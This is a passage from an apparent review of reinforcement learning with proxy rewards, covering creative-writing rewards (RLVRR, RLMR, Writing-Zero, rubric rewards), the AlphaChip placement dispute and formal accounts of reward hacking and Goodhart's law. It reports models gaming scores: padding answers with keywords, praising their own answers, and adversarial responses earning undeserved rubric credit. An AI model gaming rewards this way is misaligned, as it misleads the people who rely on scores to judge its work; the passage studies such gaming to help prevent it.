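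Metre is harder to check by rule. In *Shaer*, Abbas, Fakih and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate classical Arabic poems, each labelled with its metre, number of half-lines and a description of its content. On 3,481 test requests, 95.2% of the model's poems had the right metre, compared with 26.5% before training. The share with the right number of half-lines rose from 44.5% to 83.4%. A program can count half-lines, but a trained neural network judged the metre, so the 95.2% includes the network's mistakes.

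Readers also rated poems from Shaer and three other systems without knowing which system had written them. Abbas and colleagues describe the literary quality as competitive. But readers saw only the five highest-ranked poems from each system, so their ratings don't describe a typical poem.

### Keywords from a reference text

Outside poetry there is less form to check. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, take their checks from good answers that already exist, a method they call RLVRR. Before training, a language model reads a reference answer, lists its key points and picks out a few keywords for each. During training, an ordinary program searches new answers for those keywords. The content score is

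$$r_c=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\text{LCS}(K_m,\hat K_m)}{\max(|K_m|,|\hat K_m|)}$$

where $M$ is the number of key points, $K_m$ is the sequence of keywords for point $m$ in the reference, and $\hat K_m$ is the sequence in the new answer. LCS is the length of the longest sequence of keywords that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Each prompt has three references, and the program uses the best match for each point.

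Suppose the keywords for one point are "storm", "lighthouse", "keeper" and "lamp", in that order:

| Invented answer | Share of keywords present | RLVRR content score |
|---|---|---|
| Uses all four in the same order | 1 | 1 |
| Opens with the lamp, then the other three | 1 | 0.75 |
| Goes through all four twice | 1 | 0.5 |
| Calls the lighthouse "the tower" | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Lists the four words and stops | 1 | 1 |

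The formula penalises repetition, but it also penalises a story that tells events in a different order or uses a synonym. The bare list gets the full score, so any penalty for it has to come from the other half of the reward, a style score. A language model writes a weighted set of small Python checks for each reference, covering features such as length and formatting, and these produce the style score.

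Rewarding the share of keywords present was easy to exploit. When the team used it in place of the ordered match, the model wrote extremely long answers to cover more keywords, and its average over five benchmarks was 17.8 instead of 31.1. With the full reward, a 3-billion-parameter model did better than one trained on a reward model's scores (28.8) or one trained to imitate references for the same 10,000 prompts (26.7). Jiang and colleagues also report a substantial lead over a model trained to imitate 100,000 references, but that model scored 30.5, only 0.6 points lower. The method's speed is a stronger argument for it, since scoring added less than 1% to the time for each training step.

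Programs or judge models score the five benchmarks, which test general instruction following, so the results show little about fiction. Keywords probably suit explanations and advice better than stories, because good answers to a factual question tend to mention the same things, while two good stories about a storm may share almost no keywords.

### A writing score with a penalty for broken constraints

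Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLMR*, use a learned score for quality and a separate check for constraints. A reward model trained on 200,000 human-labelled comparisons scores the writing. A second language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, turns the request into a checklist and decides whether the text meets every item. If the text misses even one, it loses $\delta$ points:

$$\delta=\frac{n\,r_{\max}+n\gamma-\sum_i r_i}{n-k}$$

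Here $n$ is the number of texts in the group, $r_i$ are their quality scores, $k$ is the number that fail the check, and $r_{\max}$ is the highest quality score among the failures. This penalty is just large enough to put every failing text at least $\gamma$ below the group's new average, so GRPO will make the failing texts less probable. If every text fails, the formula divides by zero, and the team discards those groups.

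In the paper's example, three texts score 8, 8 and 3, and the second breaks a constraint. With $\gamma=1$, the penalty is (24 + 3 − 19)/2 = 4, which lowers the second text's score to 4 and makes the average 5. The advantages are then about 1.39, −0.46 and −0.93. Training still discourages the third text, which is weak but meets the constraint, twice as strongly as the good text that breaks it.

The team trained a 32-billion-parameter model on this reward and on three simpler ones:

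| Reward | WritingBench (out of 10) | WriteEval | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14 | 3.9% | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Writing score only | 7.05 | 8.0% | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Constraint check only | 5.73 | 1.2% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 6.4% | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.6% | 79.0% | 86.7% |

Judge models marked the first two tests, which measure writing quality. The WriteEval score is the share of texts that beat a reference chosen by human experts from the work of six strong models. The other two tests, ComplexBench and IFEval, measure constraint following. Training on the writing score alone improved the writing but weakened constraint following, and it made the model long-winded, with answers averaging more than 1,400 tokens. Training on the constraint check alone raised the ComplexBench score but slightly lowered the IFEval score, and it made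 the writing worse, as Yoon and colleagues found with countable constraints.

RLMR beat the plain average on all four tests, but the penalty may not account for most of the improvement in writing. The team also discarded groups whose scores were all very high or all very low. Without this filtering, RLMR scored 7.34 on WritingBench, only 0.21 above the plain average.

Human raters compared the models on 200 of the WriteEval prompts. RLMR won 45.5% of comparisons against the model trained only on the writing score and 33.5% against the one trained on the plain average, with ties counted separately. The abstract reports a 72.75% win rate, which the results section does not explain.

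Liao and colleagues justify the all-or-nothing check by saying that a text that meets only some of its constraints is effectively a failure, but one of their own examples suggests otherwise. In it, a doctor wants a reply to a patient's thank-you letter that begins and ends with specified sentences, word for word. The model trained on the writing score wrote a warm letter but left out the opening sentence, and the letter received 3 points. The model trained on the plain average included both sentences but wrote formulaic text between them, and its letter received 2. A program could also check for exact sentences more reliably than a language model can.

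### A judge that compares two texts

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced absolute scores with comparisons. Their judge reads two texts written for the same request, states what matters for that request, criticises both texts and gives each a score from 0 to 10. The team trained the judge on pairs that people had already ranked, rewarding it when it scored the preferred text higher.

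To train the writing model, the algorithm samples a group of texts for each prompt and picks one at random as a temporary reference. A text that beats the reference gets an advantage of +1, and any other gets −1. If nearly all the comparisons go the same way, the algorithm skips the prompt. The reference comes from the model being trained, so the standard rises as the model improves.

The team calls this a verifiable reward. A program checks the judge's choices against human labels during training, but nothing checks its judgments of new stories. The judge was also not very accurate, picking the preferred text in 57.5% of creative-writing pairs and 54.8% of pairs of everyday writing, such as social media posts. Guessing would give 50%, and a conventional reward model trained on more data reached 64.7% and 62.8%.

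Yet Writing-Zero, trained with the less accurate judge, became the better writer. The model trained with the conventional reward model began giving some gibberish answers early in training, but still scored 8.87 out of 10 on WritingBench, above Writing-Zero's 8.29. On a separate scorer, which the team had trained on human preferences for its own test prompts, Writing-Zero led by 3.84 to 2.83. The conventionally trained model also learned to praise its own answers. Explanations of how well it had met the request made up 22% of its average answer, compared with 4% for Writing-Zero.

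As with the aesthetic score for drawings, the accuracy test used ordinary outputs, so it couldn't show how each scorer would handle the odd ones a model produces during training. The two training runs also used different algorithms, so comparison may not explain the whole difference in their results.

The human test used Writing-R1, a version that had first been trained on examples. Of 166 requests, raters found it better than its starting model on 47, worse on 13 and about the same on 106. Against a version trained with the conventional reward model, the counts were 28, 18 and 120, a difference that could easily be chance. The test therefore confirmed that the training helped, but not that comparisons work better than scores.

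### How far readers agree

Readers disagree with one another, so no judge could be right 100% of the time, and 57.5% is less poor than it sounds. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), three professional annotators compared 500 pairs of answers to creative-writing prompts, with one answer in each pair from a trained model and the other from its starting model. All three chose the same answer in 70.8% of pairs. If the annotators always chose one of the two answers, any two of them agreed about 80% of the time on average.

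Some of that agreement would happen by chance, particularly since the trained model won 70.5% of the votes. Corrected for chance, the agreement is about 0.53, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Motwani and colleagues cite a similar figure for expert readers, about 0.6, from a 2023 study by Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams.

Given these votes, a scorer that behaved like one more professional reader would match each of the others about 80% of the time. A scorer that always sided with the majority would match an individual annotator on about 90% of pairs, which is the highest average any scorer could reach.

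Current judges fall short of both figures. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on story pairs ranked by professional screenwriters, and it agreed with people 68% of the time. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading model, rank more than 4,000 of the pairs twice, with the order of the stories swapped the second time. Gemini matched the screenwriters both times on only about 1,400 pairs.

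The gap between judges and readers may be smaller than it looks, because the studies compared different kinds of story pairs. A story a model wrote before training is often clearly weaker than one it wrote afterward. Two stories of similar quality are harder for both people and models to rank.

### Rubrics and their exploitation

A judge model may do better with a list of criteria. In the Rubrics as Rewards method, the judge receives a story and a rubric, which might list criteria such as a clear plot and convincing characters, and returns a number between 0 and 1. Ran and colleagues used rubrics of this kind to train models to draw and got better drawings.

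Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write stories, rewarding it according to a fixed rubric. The reward climbed steadily almost to its maximum, but the trained model's win rate against the original levelled off early, at around 55% to 65%. Its stories also became more repetitive, and a few contained stray words in other languages.

One way to make a rubric harder to exploit is to have a program score the items it can. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), when an item has a definite answer, such as a time or a number, a language model copies the value from the response and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model isn't given the correct value, so it can't fill it in for a response that left it out. A judge model marks the remaining items as 0, 0.5 or 1. Failing any essential item sets the whole reward to zero.

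The team tested the scorer on responses built to deceive it:

| | With the program | Judge model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary responses | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| Wrongly credited: no final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| Wrongly credited: adversarial | 18.0% | 21.2% |

The program made no real difference on ordinary responses. It reduced the errors that a model could learn to exploit, but nearly a fifth of the adversarial responses still earned undeserved credit.

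These experiments used questions about images, such as charts and geometry problems, not prose. The approach could work for some items in a story rubric. A model could extract the narrator's name or the year the story is set, and a program could compare it with the brief. Yu and colleagues require the extracted value to be something the response contains, not the model's verdict on it. If a model extracts "yes" for "the ending is moving" and a program confirms that the answer is "yes", the program hasn't checked whether the ending is moving.

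### Adding criteria one at a time

Motwani and colleagues kept the judge but changed how it used the rubric. A frozen copy of the starting model compares every pair of stories in a group of eight on one criterion, such as plot, and each story's score is the share of the other seven that it beats. Training begins with a single criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones split the other half equally. With four criteria, for example, the first three get a sixth each.

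The aim is to move on from each criterion before the model learns to exploit it. To choose the interval, the team trained several models on one criterion each. Each model's score on its criterion kept rising, but overall story quality peaked at about step 100 and then fell.

The team also tested the two changes separately. The figures are win rates against the untrained model on a fiction benchmark, with GPT-5.2 as the judge:

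| | Whole rubric from the start | Criteria added one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute scores | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| Comparisons between stories | 69.6% | 73.9% |

Comparing stories helped far more than adding the criteria gradually. Win rates on a second benchmark show the same pattern, although the gradual approach looks more helpful in the ratings that benchmark calculates from all its comparisons than it does in the win rates.

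The three professional annotators preferred the fully trained model's work to the original model's in 70.5% of comparisons, one of the clearest results from human judges for any reward in open-ended writing. But they didn't judge stories from the model trained on the fixed rubric, so the evidence for an advantage over ordinary rubrics comes from judge models.

### Whether a story's merits add up

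The argument for breaking quality into parts is that each part is easier to judge reliably than the whole, and it is strongest where the parts can be checked one by one. Motwani and colleagues also trained models to answer health questions, with criteria such as whether the response lists a treatment's side effects. Absolute scores worked nearly as well as comparisons on this task, raising the benchmark score by 13.4% instead of 14.6%. With stories, absolute scores lost most of the benefit. The team attributes the difference to a judge being able to score a list of side effects consistently, but not the clarity of a plot.

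How well one part of a story works may depend on the other parts. A plain sentence can be the best line in a story because everything before it was ornate, yet a judge scoring prose style might mark it down. If so, a model could improve on every item in a rubric and still write a worse story.

The single-criterion experiment gives this view some support, since the stories got worse while the chosen part improved. A defender of rubrics could reply that nobody proposes scoring plot alone, and that the other criteria exist to prevent this. Another result is harder to explain. When Claude 4.5 Opus scored stories against a rubric, the trained model averaged 40.0 out of 100, slightly below the original model's 40.8. When the same judge compared the stories directly, it preferred the trained model's 59.2% of the time. The difference in scores is small, but the rubric total clearly left out something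 that affected the judge's choice.

A rubric can help even if its total score doesn't measure how good a story is. The model trained on comparisons under the whole rubric won 69.6% of the time, and in each of those comparisons the judge was given two complete stories. The professional annotators' votes could test the question more directly. They chose the better answer on six separate criteria as well as overall, so their votes could show how often the answer that wins on most criteria is also the one people prefer.

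## Chip layouts trained on a cheap estimate of quality

Engineers can calculate whether one chip layout is faster, smaller or less power-hungry than another, whereas readers may disagree about which of two stories is better. Researchers can therefore use chip design to test directly whether training on a score that is quick to compute improves the outcome that the score stands for. The best-known case is a reinforcement learning method that Google published in *Nature* in 2021 and later named AlphaChip. It learns from a quick estimate of layout quality because the full evaluation takes too long.

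### Macro placement and the cost of a full evaluation

A large chip design may contain a few hundred big blocks, called macros, many of which are memories. It also has hundreds of thousands of standard cells, which are small logic circuits. Design software places the macros, fits the standard cells around them, adds the network that distributes the clock signal, and routes the wires. Macro placement constrains every later step.

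Once the wires are in place, the software can calculate the design's power, area and speed. Each signal has a deadline, and signals that miss it limit how fast the chip can run. Worst negative slack is the amount by which the latest signal misses its deadline, and total negative slack is the sum of these delays across all late signals.

*PPAPlace* (Chen and Han, 2026) reports that the full process took an average of 3.7 hours per layout on ten open-source circuits. *See it to Place it* (2026) reports that it can take weeks for realistic commercial designs. AlphaChip's public code tries 256 layouts in each round of training, and its documentation suggests 200 rounds, for a total of 51,200 layouts. Running the full process on all of them, at 3.7 hours each, would take almost 22 years of continuous computing. Using parallel machines would shorten the wait but not reduce the total amount of computing.

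### Wire length, density and congestion

AlphaChip divides the chip's surface into a grid, and a neural network puts the macros on it one at a time. A simpler program then positions clusters of standard cells and calculates the proxy cost

$$C = W + 0.5\,D + 0.5\,K$$

where $W$ is wire length, $D$ is density and $K$ is congestion. The reward is $-C$, so a lower cost is better. These are the weights that Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2026), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, used on the advice of Google engineers, although the code's default weight for density is 1.

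To estimate wire length, the program draws the smallest rectangle around each group of connected components and takes half its perimeter. It adds up the results and rescales the total for chip size and the number of connections. The density score is the average density of the fullest 10% of grid squares, and the congestion score is the average congestion of the 5% where space for wires is tightest. The overall quality estimate does not include timing.

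A simplified example shows how the parts combine. Suppose a chip has a grid of five squares by four. Two memories, A and B, and two logic clusters, C and D, each cover half a square. Each memory connects to both clusters, and each square has room for four wires. One layout puts A and C in one square and B and D in the next. The other puts each block in its own square, in a two-by-two group with the memories at opposite corners.

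| | Blocks paired | Blocks spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Total wire length, in squares | 2 | 4 |
| $W$ (total ÷ 36) | 0.056 | 0.111 |
| $D$ (average of the two fullest squares) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| $K$ (wires in the busiest square ÷ 4) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Proxy cost | 0.806 | 0.611 |

The divisor, 36, is the number of connections (4) multiplied by the sum of the grid's width and height (9). The spread-out layout has the lower proxy cost even though its wires are twice as long. The calculation doesn't show which layout would run faster, because that depends on which signals are time-critical, and the proxy cost treats all connections alike.

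### The dispute over AlphaChip

The *Nature* paper stated that in under six hours the method produced layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". It also reported better results than the academic placement program RePlAce and than simulated annealing, a decades-old search method. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve its score. Early on it also accepts some changes that worsen the score, which helps it escape poor arrangements.

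In 2022, a group within Google reported that properly implemented annealing did better than the new method. A year later, Cheng, Kahng and other researchers at the University of California, San Diego, reached similar conclusions in a conference paper. They had to reconstruct parts of the method because Google had not released all its code and data.

Google's researchers replied that the San Diego tests were unfair because the group had skipped pre-training (practice on other chips before the target chip), used far too little computing power, stopped some runs too early, and tested on outdated manufacturing technologies. In 2024 they published an addendum to the *Nature* paper and released a pre-trained model. The addendum says Google has used AlphaChip in production on blocks with more than 500 macros.

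Cheng and colleagues then repeated and extended their study, most recently in a March 2026 revision. They started from Google's pre-trained model, trained for twice as long as suggested, ran about ten times as many data-collection jobs as before, and added designs in 7-nanometre technology. On the one test design that Google has made public, their AlphaChip runs reached a lower proxy cost than Google's published run, which suggests they set up the method correctly.

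They also strengthened the annealing program, which now runs 80 searches in parallel and periodically replaces the weaker ones with copies of the best. Across nine cases (three designs, each in three technologies), annealing reached a lower proxy cost than pre-trained AlphaChip in six and produced shorter finished wires in seven. AlphaChip had less total lateness in most cases. For one processor design, annealing used 896 processor-hours and AlphaChip about 21,500, counting each graphics processor as ten ordinary ones.

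Pre-training mattered, as Google had argued. Training from scratch failed on a version of Google's public design enlarged to 532 macros, but training that started from Google's pre-trained model reached a proxy cost of 0.707. Annealing reached a lower cost, 0.693, in about a twentieth of the time. The San Diego group's own attempts at pre-training did worse than Google's model, and some never converged.

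The revised study answers most of Google's technical objections, but it has limits. It excludes a newer AlphaChip option that uses another program to place the standard-cell clusters, because the group wanted to test the original claims. In the clearest statistical comparison with annealing, which used nine and ten runs on one design, the group trained AlphaChip from scratch. Cheng and Kahng also helped create RePlAce, although their case relies mainly on the comparison with annealing. Google's production use shows that AlphaChip's layouts are good enough for real chips, but not that they are better than other methods would have produced.

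### Proxy cost and the finished design

Annealing and AlphaChip minimise the same proxy cost, so comparing their costs shows which is the better optimiser. It doesn't show whether the cost is worth minimising. For that, Cheng and colleagues put every layout through commercial design software. These are their results for a four-core processor called BlackParrot in one 45-nanometre technology:

| Placement method | Proxy cost | Finished wire length (m) | Power (W) | Worst lateness (ps) | Total lateness (ns) |
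|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 4.51 | 230 | 3,013 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 4.57 | 230 | 1,487 |
| Commercial placer | 1.024 | 23.1 | 4.43 | 144 | 356 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 4.49 | 191 | 868 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 | 4.47 | 97 | 322 |

The ranking by total lateness is almost the reverse of the ranking by proxy cost. The human expert's layout has the highest proxy cost and the best timing. Its estimated wire length is the same as annealing's (0.054 for both), so its higher proxy cost comes entirely from density and congestion. But crowding may do little harm if the routing software can still connect the wires. On 7-nanometre versions of the two larger designs, the human layouts had worse congestion scores than AlphaChip's, yet after routing they had either no rule violations or about as many as AlphaChip's.

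BlackParrot is an extreme case, and the five methods differ in more than their proxy costs. A fairer test compares layouts from one method. The San Diego group took 30 AlphaChip layouts of a smaller processor, all with proxy costs below 1, and calculated Kendall's rank correlation with each outcome:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

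If there are no ties, the share of pairs that the proxy cost ranks correctly is $(1+\tau)/2$.

| Outcome | Correlation with proxy cost | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Finished wire length | 0.402 | 70% |
| Power | 0.320 | 66% |
| Total lateness | 0.090 | 55% |
| Area | 0.058 | 53% |
| Worst lateness | 0.051 | 53% |

With 30 layouts, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.13 in either direction, so the proxy cost did not detectably predict timing or area. It did predict wire length and, less well, power. The correlations might have been stronger if the sample had included bad layouts, but a trained model mostly has to choose among fairly good ones.

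Timing is also hard to predict because small changes in a layout can have large effects. Three AlphaChip runs on this processor from the same random seed had proxy costs between 0.953 and 0.965, but their total lateness ranged from 164 to 355 nanoseconds.

### Shorter wires and slower circuits

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking End-to-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, found a similar mismatch with other placement methods. Their benchmark, ChiPBench, has 20 circuits and runs layouts through the open-source OpenROAD design software. They tested six AI placers, counting annealing and gradient-based programs as AI along with reinforcement learning. Most of the placers minimize macro wire length, an estimate that counts only the connections to macros. In the table, 1 is the result of OpenROAD's own placer, and lower is better.

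| Placer | Macro wire length | Finished wire length | Worst lateness | Total lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireMask-EA | 0.647 | 1.099 | 1.085 | 0.995 |
| ChiPFormer | 0.681 | 1.024 | 1.031 | 1.355 |
| AutoDMP | 0.698 | 0.950 | 1.196 | 1.540 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.836 | 1.097 | 1.121 | 1.311 |
| DREAMPlace | 0.857 | 1.059 | 1.112 | 1.025 |
| MaskPlace | 1.681 | 1.148 | 1.014 | 0.978 |

Of the six, MaskPlace did worst on macro wire length and best on both measures of lateness. AutoDMP produced the shortest finished wires but the worst timing. None of the six matched OpenROAD's placer on worst lateness.

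A more accurate estimate of wire length would not have fixed the timing, because even finished wire length had a correlation of only 0.14 with worst lateness (a positive value means that the two improve together). Macro wire length had a correlation of 0.47 with finished wire length and −0.19 with worst lateness. An estimate that also counts the standard cells had correlations of 0.92 and −0.02 with the same two measures.

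These figures are rough because only eight of the 20 circuits in this version contain macros. Chen and Han quote a correlation that is also close to zero, −0.08, between macro wire length and worst lateness in the later version of the benchmark.

One reason for the mismatch is that a circuit's speed depends on its slowest signals, while total wire length counts every connection equally. A placer can reduce the total by shortening thousands of unimportant wires while lengthening one that limits the circuit's speed. On the ariane133 processor, AutoDMP cut macro wire length by more than two thirds compared with OpenROAD's placer, but the slowest signal missed its deadline by nearly twice as much. Wang and colleagues add that the design software inserted fewer buffers, the small circuits that strengthen a signal along its route, during timing repair. This saved area and power but left the processor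 slower.

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in the version published at NeurIPS, also say that placers often overlook regularity, the orderly arrangement of macros, and dataflow, the route that data takes between the parts of a circuit. Chen and Han's baseline placer, Hier-RTLMP, takes dataflow into account, and they report that all six AI placers in the later benchmark did worse overall. The evidence for rewarding regularity is mixed. MaskRegulate, a reinforcement learning method with such a reward, had 76% less total lateness than Hier-RTLMP on one Ariane processor but more than three times as much on another.

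*See it to Place it* argues that long wires cause delay and consume power, and that results from the full process also reflect choices made after placement. Both points are true and support using wire length as one part of a score, but they don't make it a good predictor of which of two competent layouts will be faster.

### Testing a proxy before training on it

A developer can measure how well a proxy predicts the final outcome. Chen and Han did this for several candidate proxies. They used Hier-RTLMP to make 20 layouts for each of ten circuits, ran all 200 through the full process, and recorded the estimates available at each stage. They calculated how well each estimate ranked each circuit's layouts by final worst lateness.

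| Estimate | Average rank correlation | Range across circuits | Hours per layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wire length after placement | −0.03 | −0.21 to 0.14 | under 0.01 |
| Timing after placement | 0.05 | −0.14 to 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Timing with the clock network | 0.38 | −0.31 to 0.83 | 0.14 |
| Timing after global routing | 0.86 | 0.78 to 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Timing after detailed routing | 1 (the final result) | | 3.7 |

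Global routing assigns each wire a rough path, and detailed routing then fixes its exact position. Stopping after global routing takes 12 minutes instead of 3.7 hours and preserves most of the final ranking. A timing estimate made straight after placement was almost as uninformative as wire length, even though it measures the right property.

Twelve minutes is still too long to wait after every small change to a layout. Chen and Han therefore spent about 63 hours collecting 5,000 layouts with timing measured after global routing, and trained a neural network to predict that timing in under a tenth of a second. Like the aesthetic network used for vector drawings, this scorer is learned, but from measured timing instead of people's ratings. They used its gradients, which show how moving each component would change the predicted timing, to guide an existing placement program and then refine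 the result. They did not use the network for reinforcement learning.

On five circuits outside the training set, the method reduced worst lateness by 22% and total lateness by 51% compared with Hier-RTLMP. These figures come from running the full process, not from the predictor's estimates. Three of the circuits are related to circuits used in training. For the other two, the reductions were 15% and 38%.

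Another experiment supports the choice of training data. When the same network was trained on timing results from right after placement, its predictions had a Kendall correlation of only 0.13 with measured timing. Training on results from after global routing raised the correlation to 0.31. Using results from the full process raised it only slightly more, to 0.34, and took over 18 times as much computation per layout.

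The predictor was less reliable on layouts unlike those it was trained on. Its training layouts came from DREAMPlace, and its average rank correlation with worst lateness was 0.77 on new DREAMPlace layouts but 0.61 on layouts from Hier-RTLMP. During refinement of one circuit, real timing improved for about 20 steps and then began to worsen, because optimisation had moved the layout away from the training examples. Running 50 steps instead of 30 raised worst lateness by only about 1%.

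A proxy's correlation also depends on which layouts are in the sample. Wang and colleagues found that macro wire length correlated positively with finished wire length across six different placers. *EGGPlacer* (2026) compared four variants of a single placer on 20 circuits and found a correlation of −0.474. An estimate made after placing the standard cells had an average correlation of 0.520 within each circuit, but it takes longer, as *BBOPlace-Bench* (2025) points out. Because a correlation from someone else's benchmark may have the wrong sign, a developer who wants to use a proxy as a reward should test it on layouts from the model that will be trained.

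The choice may also have to vary by circuit. *CoEvoP&R* (2026) describes an audit that checks, for each design, whether a timing estimate adds enough information beyond wire length to be worth using. The estimate of worst lateness passed on three of the four designs examined. However, the audit measures how much the estimate overlaps with wire length, not how well it agrees with final timing.

### The 2026 placement challenge

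In 2026, Hudson River Trading, a trading firm, and Partcl, a start-up, held a public competition that ranked entries by their average proxy cost on a set of IBM circuits, with the same weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. According to Partcl's *macro place challenge 2026*, the organisers would then run the top seven programs on other circuits, including one or two hidden ones, and put the results through the full design process in OpenROAD. The $20,000 grand prize depends on improvements in worst lateness, total lateness and area over the average of annealing and RePlAce. An entry is disqualified if its timing on any circuit is worse than that of both methods.

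Team Archgen had the lowest average proxy cost, 0.9507. In *How team Archgen Ranked First in the HRT (Hudson River Trading)*, Naveen Venkat reports that an earlier version, with a slightly higher cost, averaged 0.076 for wire length, 0.519 for density and 1.252 for congestion. After weighting, congestion makes up about 65% of that cost and wire length 8%, so the team concentrated on congestion. At one stage it gave congestion five times its official weight when choosing which changes to try. In its later runs, the program tested almost 11.7 million changes and kept about 2% of them, accepting only those that lowered the proxy cost.

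This was a sensible way to win the ranking, but on BlackParrot a human expert's layout had the best timing and the worst congestion score. Venkat reports no timing results from the full design process, and as of December 2026 the organisers do not appear to have published any for the seven leaders.

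## How a score can rise while quality falls

The chip studies could compare a proxy with the finished circuit's performance because design software measures both. Developers who train on scores for posters or stories rarely have a separate measure of quality, so they need to know whether any score is safe to maximise without one. Theorists have worked out when a score can rise while quality falls, and several experiments have measured the gap between the two on tasks where a program can compute the right answer.

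### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A policy $\pi$ is the full set of probabilities for what a model will produce, and $J(\pi)$ is the average reward it earns. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')>J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi')<J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

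In other words, some change to the model would raise its average score and lower its average quality.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the score counts the attic and the bedroom, the robot can't raise its score by doing less useful work. If the score counts only the attic, it can, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and is worth 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2. Roughly, a score can safely leave things out only if together they matter no more than any single thing it includes. Few layout rewards would pass that test. The AeSlides reward measured four faults and left out 17 others, including unsuitable images, which affected four slides in five.

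The condition is stricter for a generative model, because it produces different outputs with different probabilities. For example, three posters might have true qualities of 10, 6 and 0 and scores of 10, 4 and 0, which rank them correctly. A model that always makes the middle poster has an average quality of 6 and an average score of 4, while one that makes the best and worst posters equally often averages 5 on both. Switching from the first model to the second raises the average score from 4 to 5 but lowers the average quality from 6 to 5.

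Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If a model's probabilities can vary continuously, any proxy that distinguishes between models is hackable unless it ranks them all exactly as true quality does. For a single prompt, the score must equal true quality apart from a change of units and zero point. The result still holds when only models that score close to the maximum, or only models close to the starting one, are considered. A KL penalty may therefore limit the damage from a hackable proxy, but it can't make the proxy unhackable.

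The theorem doesn't show that training will find the harmful change, or that the harm would be large. The definition also counts disagreements that hardly matter in practice, such as a low score for an excellent but unusual poster that training would never have produced.

The theorem also doesn't cover a finite set of policies, such as ten saved versions of a model. For a finite set, Skalse and colleagues prove that some unhackable proxy is always informative without copying the true ranking, though a developer's own proxy may not be one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions for this result. The result fails for two versions of different quality, because a proxy can only copy their true ranking, reverse it or tie them.

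Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It covers only proxies that correlate with true quality under the starting model. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it is worse than the starting model. This is closer to what worries developers. Training on countable writing constraints alone roughly fits this definition, since the answers became worse than before training. In the floor plans, slightly less accurate room sizes may have been an acceptable trade-off for fewer overlaps.

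### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern usually breaks down when people start using it to control something (recounted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways this can happen in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018).

| Form | How the score and the goal come apart | A case from earlier sections |
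|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for noise | Among good AlphaChip layouts, a lower proxy cost hardly predicted better timing |
| Extremal | Selection moves outputs into a range where the old relationship fails | An aesthetic score that matched ratings of ordinary drawings also favoured icons covered in needless strokes |
| Causal | Acting on the measure breaks its link to the goal | Textured backgrounds raised a slide's whitespace score without adding content |
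| Adversarial | An agent with different goals exploits the measure | Responses written to deceive a rubric scorer earned undeserved credit 18% of the time |

These forms often occur together, so a case can fit more than one row. For example, a model that learned to declare a canvas of one unit by one unit could have learned this without intending to deceive the scoring program. If a model produces a tiny canvas by accident and receives a high score, GRPO makes tiny canvases more common.

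Regressional effects are the easiest to allow for. A basketball coach who picks players by height alone can expect them to be less good than their height suggests. *Embedded Agency* points out that extremal effects are harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply outside the familiar range. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how common very large errors in the measure are. If such errors are rare enough, an extremely high score still usually indicates a good output. Otherwise, the highest scores may come mostly from errors.

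Gao, Schulman and Hilton published the best-known measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and used imperfect copies of it as the training reward. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then fell. Other researchers later found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Because the gold scores came from a model, the curves measure disagreement between two models, not between a model and people.

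### Acceptance and the hacked share

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes reward hacking with two numbers. The acceptance rate $p$ is the share of a model's outputs that pass the verifier, and the hacked share $q$ is the share of those passes that are errors. Correct outputs that pass therefore make up $p(1-q)$ of all outputs. If each pass earns a reward of 1 and each failure earns 0, the average reward is $p$.

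| | Early in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate $p$ (average reward) | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Hacked share $q$ | 0.10 | 0.40 |
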